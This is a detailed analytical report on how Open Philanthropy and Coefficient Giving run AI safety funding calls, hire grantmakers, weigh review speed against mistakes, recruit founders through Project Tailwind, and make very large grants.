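| Technical safety, 2025 | Researchers for known problems | $50K–$5M | 300 words, continuous review with a deadline | No separate total |

Asking for a short form first, instead of several pages, saved applicants a lot of work. Suppose that 600 people apply and staff invite 120 of them to write a full proposal. If the form takes an hour and the proposal four, applicants spend 1,080 hours in total. They would spend 2,400 hours if all 600 had to write full proposals at the start, and most of that time would go into proposals that fail.

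For staff, the short form matters less than one might expect. Suppose they spend 10 minutes on each of the 600 forms and three hours on each of the 120 full proposals, and then investigate 60 projects for 40 hours each:

*100 + 360 + 2,400 = 2,860 hours.*

In this invented example, staff would have saved only 50 hours, less than 2% of the total, if 300 of the weakest applicants had stayed away. Inviting and investigating half as many projects would have cut the total to 1,480 hours. This difference suggests why Open Philanthropy could welcome speculative applications in 2025 and yet had to raise its standard for the governance call. Good proposals take weeks of work, and a higher standard saves that time by turning away some that the funder might have been glad to support.

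A call with an open topic makes the first reading of applications harder, because staff must judge work in fields they don't know. ACX Grants, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts ideas on a wide range of subjects. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), it funded 42 of 654 applications and rejected some others because the evaluators could not examine them in enough depth. A narrow call avoids much of this problem, since staff can write the criteria in advance and learn one subject well.

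A fixed deadline lets staff compare all the proposals before they commit any money, but it also concentrates their work, and applicants may have to wait for the next round. Continuous review lets people apply when they are ready and get an earlier answer, but good proposals may receive money before better ones arrive. The governance team dealt with this by setting no target for the number of grants and supporting anything that cleared its funding bar, which gave up much of the advantage of comparing proposals. The technical team combined continuous review with a deadline, which seems a reasonable compromise, although it still had to extend the process by several months.

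Funders can also save time by giving less feedback, which leaves more work to applicants. The governance and evaluations teams told people not to expect comments on most first forms, so that staff could concentrate on promising proposals. The technical team was more generous and invited some applicants to "revise and resubmit", which gave it a second look at ideas that were nearly good enough. This was probably worth the extra reading because so many researchers were new to the subject.

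In 2015, the Future of Life Institute used a panel of outside experts to choose projects. Open Philanthropy's later calls relied more on its own staff. Outside researchers commented on drafts of the benchmark and evaluations calls, technical advisers helped choose the 21 areas, and the governance team could also ask outside advisers about individual applications. Staff reviewers can follow a proposal from the first form to the final budget and learn from the result, but the funder can miss good proposals that its staff don't know enough to judge.

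### What the list leaves out

Staff acknowledged that the 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not a list of the most important problems. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund research outside the list but gave priority to proposals within it. Researchers who need money have a strong incentive to adapt their work to such a list. A call for proposals is meant to change what people work on, so this is partly a success, but it does harm if the funder has chosen the wrong topics or if applicants abandon better ideas of their own.

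The clearest tension in the technical call concerned superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Staff thought that many current safety methods would fail on such systems because they depend on the AI being unable to outwit its supervisors. Staff were far from confident that any existing method would work, and they wanted fundamental research. Yet they put daggers next to both new approaches to aligning superintelligence and conceptual research on the risks.

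The high bar may be justified, because proposals for entirely new approaches are hard to judge, as Open Philanthropy had learned from evaluating MIRI, and an open invitation might attract many poor ones. Other topics on the list are also relevant to superintelligence, including the starred work on estimating rare misbehaviour. But a high bar also discourages good applicants, and Open Philanthropy applied it to a problem for which it believed existing ideas might not be enough.

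A critic who had spoken to Coefficient Giving's staff three times made a similar point in a comment on Mendel's post. The critic had come to think that the organisation could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly did not, because few of its grantmakers understood those problems deeply enough. Conversations with researchers did little to correct this, since most of them were asking for money. The critic had sent staff a list of about ten people who might help. Many of them did not want to leave research to become grantmakers but would be interested in regranting, in which a funder gives outside experts a budget to distribute.

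Mendel's colleague gave some support to this diagnosis. The colleague thought that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and interpretability, because nobody else knew those areas as well. The colleague also suspected that the team was neglecting other areas of similar size. Adding a topic to the list would do little if nobody on the staff could recognise a good application, so a funder can widen its calls by hiring people with different expertise or by using outside reviewers.

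### The call that Coefficient Giving closed

In late 2025, Muehlhauser reported in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders received no promising applications for most of the activities he would like to see. He wanted new projects to advise governments in neglected countries, write better specifications of how models should behave, build software to stop thieves from copying a model, and develop ways to verify an international treaty on AI. He wanted his team to fill these gaps through active grantmaking, by recruiting founders itself.

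Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says the AI governance call closed on 25 January 2026 because staff wanted to spend more of their time identifying critical gaps and filling them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gave the same reason in May 2026. The technical call had closed as scheduled in 2025.

Staff closed the call even though they were pleased with the applications they had funded and expected the team's total giving to grow in 2026. In October 2024 they had tried the milder step of raising the standard for applications, which saved time by giving up the weaker proposals. Closing the call meant giving up some of the best ones as well, so staff must have thought that recruiting founders was a better use of their time than even a fairly selective public call. They had private information about both but have not published a comparison.

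Some of the gaps may have come from the design of this call. It favoured people with a record of similar work and discouraged broad new organisations, so it was unlikely to attract many founders. Muehlhauser could have published his list of gaps as a narrower call, with money to start organisations. His 2025 post partly did this by inviting readers who wanted to work on a gap to send a short expression of interest. But someone who could run such a project may have a good job and no plan to leave it, and a notice on a funder's website does little to persuade them. They may also need help finding colleagues and shaping the idea.

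The closure mainly hurts people whom the staff don't know. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for donors, describes Coefficient Giving's grants as usually coming from its own research rather than from applications. If staff look for founders mainly through people they already trust, they can check references more easily but will miss capable strangers, and Karnofsky's old worry about an echo chamber becomes more serious. Inviting expressions of interest and reading them a few times a year would preserve some of the benefit with modest effort, provided that staff had time to investigate the best ones.

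Coefficient Giving still expects to open more public calls for AI governance, though it has set no date. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which advertises a fellowship with the technical team, lists writing part of a future call among the possible tasks, which would involve long literature reviews and consultation with many outside experts. In June 2026, Mousa's *Coefficient Giving RFP* announced a call from another part of the organisation for work on global health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI. That team was new to the subject and did not yet know who could work on it.

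## Finding enough staff to make the grants

Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call to save staff time. Karnofsky had already described staff time as scarcer than money in 2016, but the organisation was slow to act on this. Berger reported in March 2024 that grants from its catastrophic-risk teams had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff had only doubled. He concluded that the organisation had hired too slowly and could not take all the opportunities that appeared once AI risk became a mainstream concern.

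### One person for technical safety

The technical safety programme lost its three main grantmakers in 2021, when Dewey, Catherine Olsson and their manager, Nick Beckstead, left for other work. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Asya Bergal the smaller ones, until both moved on too. Cotra, who had been a researcher, started making grants in autumn 2022 and was soon running the programme alone. She recounted this history in *New roles on my team* (2023).

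FTX collapsed within weeks of Ajeya Cotra's start, and she spent the next few months on applications from people who had lost FTX funding. Meanwhile, a contact sent her a list of academics he thought should be invited to apply. Cotra later wrote that she had been interested but had no time to follow up, and that she should have approached at least a few of them. Losses like this are easy to miss because there are no rejected proposals to count.

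Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and a similar amount in 2023 as of October. She thought the figure could easily double with more staff. But she noted that both totals were considerably higher than in the several years before, even though more people had worked on the programme then.

The governance team was short of people for a different reason. Muehlhauser had led its grantmaking since about 2019, but he delayed hiring because his priorities kept changing and he worried about hiring people for jobs that might disappear. In *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session with staff, he called the delay a mistake and wished he had begun hiring by 2021 at the latest. He had since added three people, and all four were constantly turning down opportunities. New staff might have helped him settle on a strategy sooner,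 though his reason for waiting was understandable.

### The hiring round of 2023

Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 catastrophic-risk posts in late September 2023. The announcement, *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles* (2023), described teams that had turned away promising projects without investigating them, and estimated that they were probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars in ways that more hours of work would reveal. Berger later summed up the year's expansion as "more about staffing than funding" and expected ten to fifteen hires from the round.

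Staffing was not the only reason giving stayed flat in 2023. The assets available to Open Philanthropy had fallen by about half during 2022 before partly recovering. It had paused new catastrophic-risk commitments until early 2023, and after FTX collapsed it raised its funding bar. Still, later figures fit Cotra's estimate fairly well. Technical safety grants totaled $40 million to $50 million in 2024, depending on the count, and part of the increase probably came through the benchmarks call. Cotra had put off any such call until she had help reading the applications.

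Hiring was difficult even for a well-known employer. About three weeks after the advertisement appeared, the technical team had 53 applicants and the governance team had about twice as many, though staff expected more near the deadline. Eli Rose, of the capacity-building team, said that in earlier rounds his team would often have hired nobody without the best one to three candidates. Some rounds did end without a hire. He guessed that the hiring standard had been somewhat too high.

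Pay was part of the problem. Open Philanthropy set salaries at the 75th percentile of a survey of large foundations, but a technical candidate could earn more at an AI laboratory and sometimes at a safety non-profit. Staff accepted that it was fair to compare their salaries with those at the non-profits, and raised the advertised pay for some technical posts. When Favaloro built a second technical team the following year, his first hires were junior.

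### What an investigation involves

A grantmaker has to judge whether a project would matter if it succeeded and whether the people running it can make it succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide based partly on interviews with Coefficient Giving's staff, reports that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less common in AI safety than in some other fields. Grantmakers mostly compare a proposal with similar past grants and discuss it with colleagues, though rough calculations help with narrower questions, such as how likely a bill is to pass.

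Applicants naturally present themselves well, so grantmakers talk to former colleagues and neutral experts as well as reading the application. The guide gives an example that blends several real cases. An applicant's last project fell apart because the applicant screamed at subordinates, but the person has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with a new team. The grantmaker, who might never have learned of the episode without calling former colleagues, must decide how much it should count and how to monitor the new project if it goes ahead.

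Grantmakers also have to ask why a promising project still needs money. Other funders may have declined it for good reasons, a problem economists call adverse selection. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he first looks for whatever would make him say no soonest, which saves him time and lets the applicant make other plans.

If the answer is still yes, the grantmaker settles the terms. These might include paying for only one part of the work, increasing one budget and cutting another, or holding back the second half of the money until the project reaches a milestone. The grantmaker then writes up the case for senior colleagues. Hazell (2026) explained in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that a grant can look obviously good to someone who has spent months on the subject but not to the person who must approve it. Hazell, who worked on Coefficient Giving's governance team for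 two and a half years, guessed that he spent a third of his time on other things, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos and hiring.

### Hours per dollar

Muehlhauser's team makes grants in response to applications, renews grants to organisations it already supports, and designs new projects and recruits founders for them. These three approaches take very different amounts of staff time per dollar granted. A grantmaker who works 1,800 hours a year and, like Hazell, spends a third of them on other things would have 1,200 hours for grants. The grant sizes and hours below are invented.

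| Kind of grant | Size | Hours per grant | Hours per $1M | Moved in 1,200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application from a new group | $1M | 40 | 40 | $30M |
| Renewal and expansion | $5M | 40 | 8 | $150M |
| Project created by staff | $2M | 300 | 150 | $8M |

A renewal takes little time relative to the money granted because the grantmaker already knows the people and can check what they did with the last grant. A new project takes longer because someone has to study the area, decide what is missing, approach possible founders (most of whom will say no) and help the one who agrees. In this example, a grantmaker who moves 400 hours from renewals to new projects gives away about $47 million less in a year. New projects may still be the better use of that time if colleagues can handle the renewals and nobody else would have started the projects.

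Large renewals account for the dollars, while the staff shortage affects the slower work, so a funder can report a severe shortage in a year when its giving more than doubles.

Some grant renewals are slow for good reasons. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, replying to comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explained that staff use renewals to push grantees into new areas or help them fill important posts. One colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing problems in information security, which led to new programmes at Heron.

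### What one more grantmaker is worth

Muehlhauser wrote that post in May 2026 to attract applicants. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He argued that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

The lower figure is close to the average for existing staff. Muehlhauser expected the AI grantmakers to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money in 2026. The capacity-building team's 11 staff are a third of these grantmakers, so there are about 33, and each would move about $30 million on average. But a few huge renewals pull the average up, and a newcomer is unlikely to lead one. Muehlhauser also expected most of the new staff time on his own team to go into strategy and creating projects, which is the slowest way to move money. So $30 million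 in a first year may be optimistic for that team.

Even if the figure is right, the hire is not worth $30 million. The money would still exist a year later, and most of it could still do good. The hire's contribution is the value that the delay would have destroyed:

*value of one year's work = d × s × M − C − A*

Here *M* is the money the new grantmaker directs, *s* is the share of it that would otherwise have been granted a year later, and *d* is the share of its value lost in a year's delay, after allowing for any investment income. *C* is the cost of employing the person, and *A* is the value of the best other work that person could have done.

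If all $30 million would have waited and the delay costs 20%, the hire saves

*0.20 × 1 × $30 million = $6 million.*

The hire is as useful as an extra $6 million to give away now. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks* advertised salaries of $151,800 to $319,500, so $500,000 is a reasonable guess at the full cost of employment. If the person would otherwise have done research worth $1 million a year, the net gain is $4.5 million after subtracting both.

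How much a delay matters depends mainly on how much time is left. If transformative AI is five years away, a project that would do equally useful work each year until then loses a fifth of its value by starting a year late. With 20 years left, it loses a twentieth. The table shows the gain before subtracting *C* and *A*.

| Years left | Loss from one year's delay | All $30M would have waited | Half would have waited | A quarter would have waited |
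|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | $1.5M | $0.75M | $0.4M |
| 5 | 20% | $6M | $3M | $1.5M |
| 3 | 33% | $10M | $5M | $2.5M |

If the hire costs $1.5 million, it pays off in most of the cases with timelines of five years or less, and in none of the cases with 20-year timelines. So the urgency of Muehlhauser's appeal depends on short timelines as well as on the amount of money waiting to be spent. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving gave another reason to hurry. It expects a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well.

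A grantmaker could be worth more than this if the backlog lasts longer than a year. With five years left, a two-year wait would cost $12 million. Some projects also disappear while they wait. Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major laboratory and had other job offers. They started a new organisation with seed money from Coefficient Giving, and she thought a slower decision would probably have lost them. If a $5 million project like this is twice as good as an ordinary grant, losing it costs the equivalent of $5 million, nearly as much as delaying the whole $30 million by a year.

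A good grantmaker also stops bad grants. The 2023 hiring announcement argued, in simplified form, that an investigation that correctly prevents a worthless $200,000 grant is as useful as giving the funder another $200,000. Somebody who improved the use of $30 million by 5% in this way would add the equivalent of $1.5 million, regardless of how long the money would otherwise have gone unspent.

*A* could be much larger too. Hazell suggests that people considering the career estimate what they could achieve with $10 million to $30 million in grants, subtract what would have happened anyway, and compare the result with what they could achieve as researchers. If delay loses 20% of a grant's value, that subtraction removes most of the total. He also thinks that founding and scaling an ambitious organisation may be even more neglected than grantmaking, and some people could do either.

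### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Muehlhauser's post four days later, and his comment received more votes than the post. He asked why five well-regarded groups (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) could each use another $10 million if Coefficient Giving had unspent money.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups. His general reasons included that a grantee might want other donors, that its next million might fall below the funding bar, or that it might be waiting for renewal. He also suggested that a group might already have a large grant that Alexander had not heard about. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the previous year.

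This answers the charge that the gaps prove the staff shortage is imaginary. It does not show how much of the $50 million each explanation accounts for, which only Coefficient Giving could say. Alexander's point also holds to some extent even for grants below the bar. A top-up for an organisation that staff already know takes very little time. If a year's delay really removes 20% of a grant's value, a quick top-up is better than leaving the same money idle for a year whenever it does more than 80% as much good as a usual grant made today. Either Coefficient Giving's staff thought such top-ups were considerably worse than their usual grants, or they should have been making more of them.

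Alexander's second objection drew on his experience at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people temporarily to recommend grants. In a month or two, they direct millions of dollars, mostly to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it does harm, the fund should stop.

A third possibility is that the fund does good but makes more mistakes than a slower process would. Muehlhauser's reply suggested this. He also funded many of the fund's grantees, but he knew things about a few of them that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same choices. A commenter suggested that he share those doubts with the fund. Muehlhauser's main answer was that, as far as he knew, nearly all of the fund's grants responded to applications, whereas most of his new staff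 would create projects.

That reply explains why he needed more people than the fund did, but it leaves open whether creating projects works. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought Coefficient Giving had plenty of money and few strong applicants, which would leave an ordinary grantmaker with little to do. He said the case for hiring therefore depended on how well staff could create good projects themselves, and he had seen no evidence that justified confidence in this. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far without giving examples, and Hazell has written that many of the best results he knows of are too sensitive to describe. They may be right, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

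Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 were full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 people. He thought that was plenty, especially since many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who answered him thought his figure for the field was too low, and that it was more useful to count how many people could join the field if somebody funded them. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and wrote that if money was abundant and projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead. In terms of the calculation above, he was arguing that *A* is larger than recruiters assume.

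### Did the appeal mislead applicants?

Alexander's other complaint was about fairness. Hazell had told him that grantmakers needed perhaps six years of experience, and Alexander thought the advertisements should make this clear so that thousands of people didn't waste their time.

Muehlhauser disagreed with Hazell's earlier answer. He named four people, including Hazell, whom he had hired straight from university or around graduate school and who had directed a lot of grant money within 18 months. He said only specialist and senior posts really needed experience. Hazell then clarified that the shortage of senior people was greater, but that junior people could do well if they had more than intelligence and goodwill. Months later, a commenter added that all four of Muehlhauser's examples had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

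Experience is not a fixed requirement, but the complaint about wasted effort is still fair. Muehlhauser had written that Coefficient Giving extended the deadline because too few people had applied. According to a rejection email that one applicant posted in June, the round eventually drew more than 1,500 applications for an advertised ten or more posts. If each applicant spent three hours on the first stage, that adds up to 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Recruiters can honestly think 1,500 applications are not enough if few applicants meet their standard, but they could have told readers roughly how many people they expected to apply and to hire.

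Several commenters also asked why the organisation doesn't hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser said that it sometimes does, but that many candidates fall below its standard and a weak hire would use up managers' time. One reader doubted that this could justify leaving millions of dollars unspent, and the arithmetic partly supports this doubt. At a 20% cost of delay, a hire who moved only $10 million would save $2 million. But if supervising that person kept a manager from moving another $10 million, the saving would disappear.

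Higher pay would be another way to fill posts. Giving all 33 grantmakers an extra $150,000 a year would cost about $5 million, less than the $6 million that one additional grantmaker might save. The raise would be worth it if each year it brought in one more suitable person who was not already doing equally useful work for a grantee.

### Doing more with the same people

A researcher commenting as Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving did not accept less rigour instead of hiring more staff. Hazell, who had by then moved to another funder, replied in late June that AI safety grantmakers already seemed less demanding than a year earlier. In September Coefficient Giving confirmed that a project that spring had shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the bar for funding. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides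 the investigator.

Requiring fewer approvals saves time for investigators as well as approvers. According to Hazell, much of an investigator's work is explaining a subject to people who know less about it, so an investigator who answers to one well-informed colleague has less to write. But a single well-informed approver is likely to share the investigator's assumptions.

Larger grants save even more staff time. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025 for about $400 million, an average of about $1.8 million. At that average, it would have to make about 565 grants to spend $1 billion. One of Muehlhauser's readers observed that legal and administrative work also depends more on the number of grants than on their size. Longer grants save time too, because a three-year grant replaces three annual investigations with one, but staff lose two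 natural occasions to notice that a project is failing. Because large, long grants mostly suit organisations with a track record, a funder that relies on them to save time will tend to favour groups it already knows.

Regranting lets people outside the organisation decide which grants to make. Open Philanthropy had tried this in other fields through a $150 million challenge, completed in 2023, that supported grantmakers at other organisations. In AI safety, it gave $12 million to the research organisation FAR.AI to distribute to academics and independent researchers. But FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it has limited capacity to evaluate researchers, so it can consider only those nominated by trusted experts. FAR.AI therefore faced the same shortage as Open Philanthropy. Regranting adds capacity only when the people outside have time to evaluate grants, and good researchers rarely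 have time to spare.

Outside reviewers face a similar limit. One commenter asked why AI safety funders did not make more use of paid part-time experts to assess applications, as government programmes and other fields routinely do. Part of the reason may be that reviewers cannot always settle how good the research is, as a dozen of them could not when Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI. Reviewers can save a lot of time on narrower technical questions, but they are less help in deciding whether somebody can run an organisation. In a small field, many of them will also be friends or competitors of the applicant.

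Junior staff add capacity sooner than senior staff because more candidates are available, but they need managers. In 2024 Berger feared that new hires would be too junior on average, and planned both to prepare existing staff for more senior work and to recruit from outside. Support staff can take some work off managers in the meantime. In late 2025, *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025) advertised several chief-of-staff posts, including one to help leaders oversee the whole catastrophic-risk portfolio.

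Peter Slattery, another of Muehlhauser's readers, proposed a cheaper way to find grantmakers. Coefficient Giving could give promising applicants small budgets or part-time work, then offer more responsibility to those who choose grants well. Some of the 1,500 people it rejected in 2026 would be an obvious group to start with. A few months is long enough to see whether someone asks good questions and notices weak answers, though too short to learn whether their grants succeeded. An application form gives only slight evidence of these skills.

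As of September, after these changes, Coefficient Giving still called staff time "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact", though it was on course to more than double its giving. This would make sense if faster procedures had made it much easier to move money but had helped less with creating projects.

### Ten million dollars in twelve days

Coefficient Giving cites a grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as an example of its new speed. In July 2026, Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and announced that he would leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he had written a paper in 2025 on ways that AI could kill most or all of humanity.

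About six weeks later he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch, of the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch in 2016, and became the institute's scientific director. Coefficient Giving supplied the first $10 million and approved the grant 12 days after first discussing it. The institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview with Tsimerman for a German newspaper. It is still looking for other donors, and its first research term begins in January 2027.

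An ordinary investigation of one to three months might have finished after the institute's launch date. Delay alone would have mattered little. If a grant loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, approving $10 million in 12 days instead of three months preserves about $430,000. The case for hurrying depends on whether waiting would have lost the opportunity. The prizewinner had just announced a move to a leading AI laboratory, and a slow reply could have sent him there. But neither side has explained when he changed his mind. If he had already decided to start the institute, a slower grant might only have delayed its opening by a few months, with the same people.

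Some of what a grantmaker would normally check was already public, including that Tsimerman is an outstanding mathematician and that he had thought about AI risk before the money appeared. Hemmadi (2026) wrote in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring the risks of AI. It was harder to judge whether mathematical theory can do this for real AI systems, and Open Philanthropy struggled with much the same kind of question when it considered MIRI.

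The institute also plans to skip academic peer review so that it can publish quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. That would remove an outside check a funder might have relied on later. Tsimerman also intends to work with OpenAI and other laboratories, which could make the research more useful or compromise the institute's independence.

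Another two months of investigation might not have answered any of these questions. It was reasonable to make an initial grant and reassess before the next one, provided that Coefficient Giving is prepared to stop funding. A 12-day review is more likely to have missed practical questions, such as whether the founders agree on who decides what, or who will manage dozens of theorists.

### The mistakes that speed lets through

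Slow decisions have also done damage. In 2021 the research group Rethink Priorities published a report on lead poisoning that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. By Berger's account, Open Philanthropy took another two and a half years to start working seriously on the problem, and made only three grants on it in the meantime. Each decision to wait for more information had seemed sensible at the time. Berger concluded that the organisation should have acted sooner, even at the risk of having to cut back later.

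How many extra mistakes a funder should accept depends on how bad they are. Suppose a grantmaker makes 20 grants a year with careful reviews, of which 2 are bad, or 30 with quick reviews, of which 6 are bad. Quick reviews produce 24 good grants instead of 18. If bad grants merely waste money, a funder with more money than it can place should accept the higher failure rate. But if they do harm, quick reviews add 6 good grants and 4 harmful ones, and the overall result is worse than with careful reviews if the average bad grant does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a good grant does good.

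Quick review suits grants whose worst outcome is wasted money, such as computing power for a research team with a good record. It is riskier for advocacy, for work that could speed up AI development, and for anything that could discredit other people in the field. Grantmakers who spoke to 80,000 Hours regretted some grants of this sort, including advocacy that provoked a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. Such mistakes often harm people other than the funder and the grantee, so neither of the two has enough reason to look for them.

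More approvers would not necessarily catch risks to other people. Open Philanthropy helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a large property near Oxford, as a venue for conferences and retreats. Berger, then joint chief executive, did not object because he saw no great risk to Open Philanthropy and did not think it was his place to stop the purchase. Critics mocked the building as a castle for effective altruists, and the ridicule hurt people who had nothing to do with the purchase. Two approvers are enough if one of them is responsible for asking who else could be harmed. Adding more may not help if each of them leaves that question to the others.

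Hurried staff also turn down good projects, especially unfamiliar ones. In 2019 MATS was a side project of some Stanford students, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000, which Berger now counts among the small, speculative grants that led to some of Open Philanthropy's most important grantees. A hurried reviewer could easily have passed over MATS in favor of established groups.

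Coefficient Giving could find out what its faster process misses by having someone uninvolved fully investigate ten quickly approved grants, chosen at random. At 40 hours each, this would take about a third of the 1,200 hours that one grantmaker has for grants in a year. The same person could also review ten quick rejections. Staff would probably learn more from these, since they seldom find out when they were wrong to reject a project.

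## Founding new organisations and making very large grants

MATS got its first grant because a few Stanford students had already thought of the programme and wanted to run it. By late 2025, Coefficient Giving's staff had a long list of projects that nobody had offered to run. They had also come to think some of their strongest grantees had plans that were too small. In the three-input model, a new organisation increases the number of fundable teams (*T*), and a bigger plan increases the amount each team can use (*c*).

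There is fairly good evidence that projects lacked founders. Muehlhauser and Favaloro both reported a shortage of good projects to fund. But such a shortage can also mean that capable people looked at a problem and saw no way to make progress on it.

It is harder to tell whether existing organisations' plans were too small. Coefficient Giving reports that several grantees proposed bigger plans, with more money for computing and salaries, after its grantmakers encouraged them to. Non-profits usually find ways to spend more when their main funder tells them they should, so the bigger plans don't prove that the old ones were too modest. Coefficient Giving staff add that not every organisation should grow.

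### Starting an organisation that nobody has proposed

Muehlhauser's team had created organisations through active grantmaking before, but in late 2025 he wanted to do it on a much larger scale. One thing he listed as missing was a better system for tracking and reporting AI incidents. A grantmaker would first find out who already collects such reports, what they miss, and whether better records would change anyone's decisions. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes this stage on the technical team as interviewing outside experts and writing up a possible project's importance, neglectedness and tractability.

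The grantmaker would then outline an organisation that could do the work and look for someone to lead it. Coefficient Giving advertised for recruiters to help with this search and offered $5,000 for a successful referral to the job. Once a candidate is interested, the two sides redesign the project around the founder's strengths and views, as *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes. The funder pays for the first staff and helps the organisation start only after this redesign.

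The same list included tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour outside the laboratory and ways for companies or countries to keep a crisis from escalating. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving added a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better technology for monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Some of these projects need engineers and others need diplomats or accountants, so no single training programme could supply all the founders.

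Incubators also help start organisations by supporting people who already want to found one. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25 with 11 young AI safety organisations, some of which soon received their first funding. An incubator can advise a group of founders together, but it has less control over which gaps they fill.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began publicly looking for founders through Project Tailwind, which invites people to start ambitious organisations that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. AI had nothing similar until recently, and staff think that many basic problems still have nobody responsible for them.

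Staff want "philanthropic founders", people with an entrepreneur's drive who will work on things that markets don't pay for. Useful backgrounds include machine-learning research, building security-critical systems, auditing, running a company and spotting talent. Staff are particularly interested in employees of the leading AI companies, many of whom they think could do more good with a project of their own.

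Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant.

| Stage | Amount | Usual length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2M | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, find a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2M–$20M | 18–36 months | Launch the organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20M to more than $200M | Not given | Back an exceptional founding team, or expand an organisation with a strong record |

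If each employee costs $300,000 a year, the largest pre-seed grant pays for four or five people for 18 months, and the largest seed grant pays for about 22 people for three years. A founder whose idea is going well can ask for seed money after three months, before the pre-seed grant runs out.

Tailwind also has a list of initiatives, which Astral Codex Ten summarised as technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, each idea has an endorsement from a grantmaker who has thought about the problem and wants to fund a solution. Existing teams can apply to work on these ideas, and founders can propose others. This is close to the narrower call that Muehlhauser could have issued when he closed the governance call.

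A call for research proposals funds answers to questions the funder has already chosen. The 2025 technical call also held new organisations to a higher standard than other applicants. Tailwind's staff mainly judge whether somebody can build an organisation, and they expect the idea to change. A pre-seed grant can be a success even if the founder spends a few months talking to people in the area and decides to join one of them. Staff recommend these conversations and will consider funding a new team inside an existing organisation.

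They are also doing more to reach people who wouldn't read a funder's website. Tailwind has talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, and pitch days with partner organisations. Strong applicants can go straight to a short meeting, and staff try to decide soon afterwards. This faster process is worse for weaker or less conventional applicants. Staff don't expect to answer everyone, and they automatically filter out submissions that their software flags as AI-generated, which will probably exclude some people who wrote their own.

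Tailwind was still open in mid-October, with no deadline, according to Manifund (2026), a platform that gives small budgets to individual grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has published no count of applications and named no organisation that Tailwind has started. It made its largest grants to new organisations before Tailwind, so they are weak evidence of how well a public call for founders works.

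### Three very large grants

The largest sums in Tailwind's range would have been extraordinary for AI safety only two years earlier. Three grants from 2026 show how Coefficient Giving uses sums of this size.

| Recipient | Amount | Length | Published conditions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | Not published | $52M depends on hiring and computing needs | Start a large organisation for theoretical and experimental alignment research |
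| Redwood Research | More than $70M | Two years | None | Expand research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems |
| Epoch AI | $68M | Three years | None | Roughly triple capacity to track AI progress and its economic effects |

Resolution is the most unusual because it was only weeks old when its grant was reported. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its seven founding members came from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small non-profit that applies pure mathematics to neural networks. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the grant on 10 July and put it at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI started as a non-profit.

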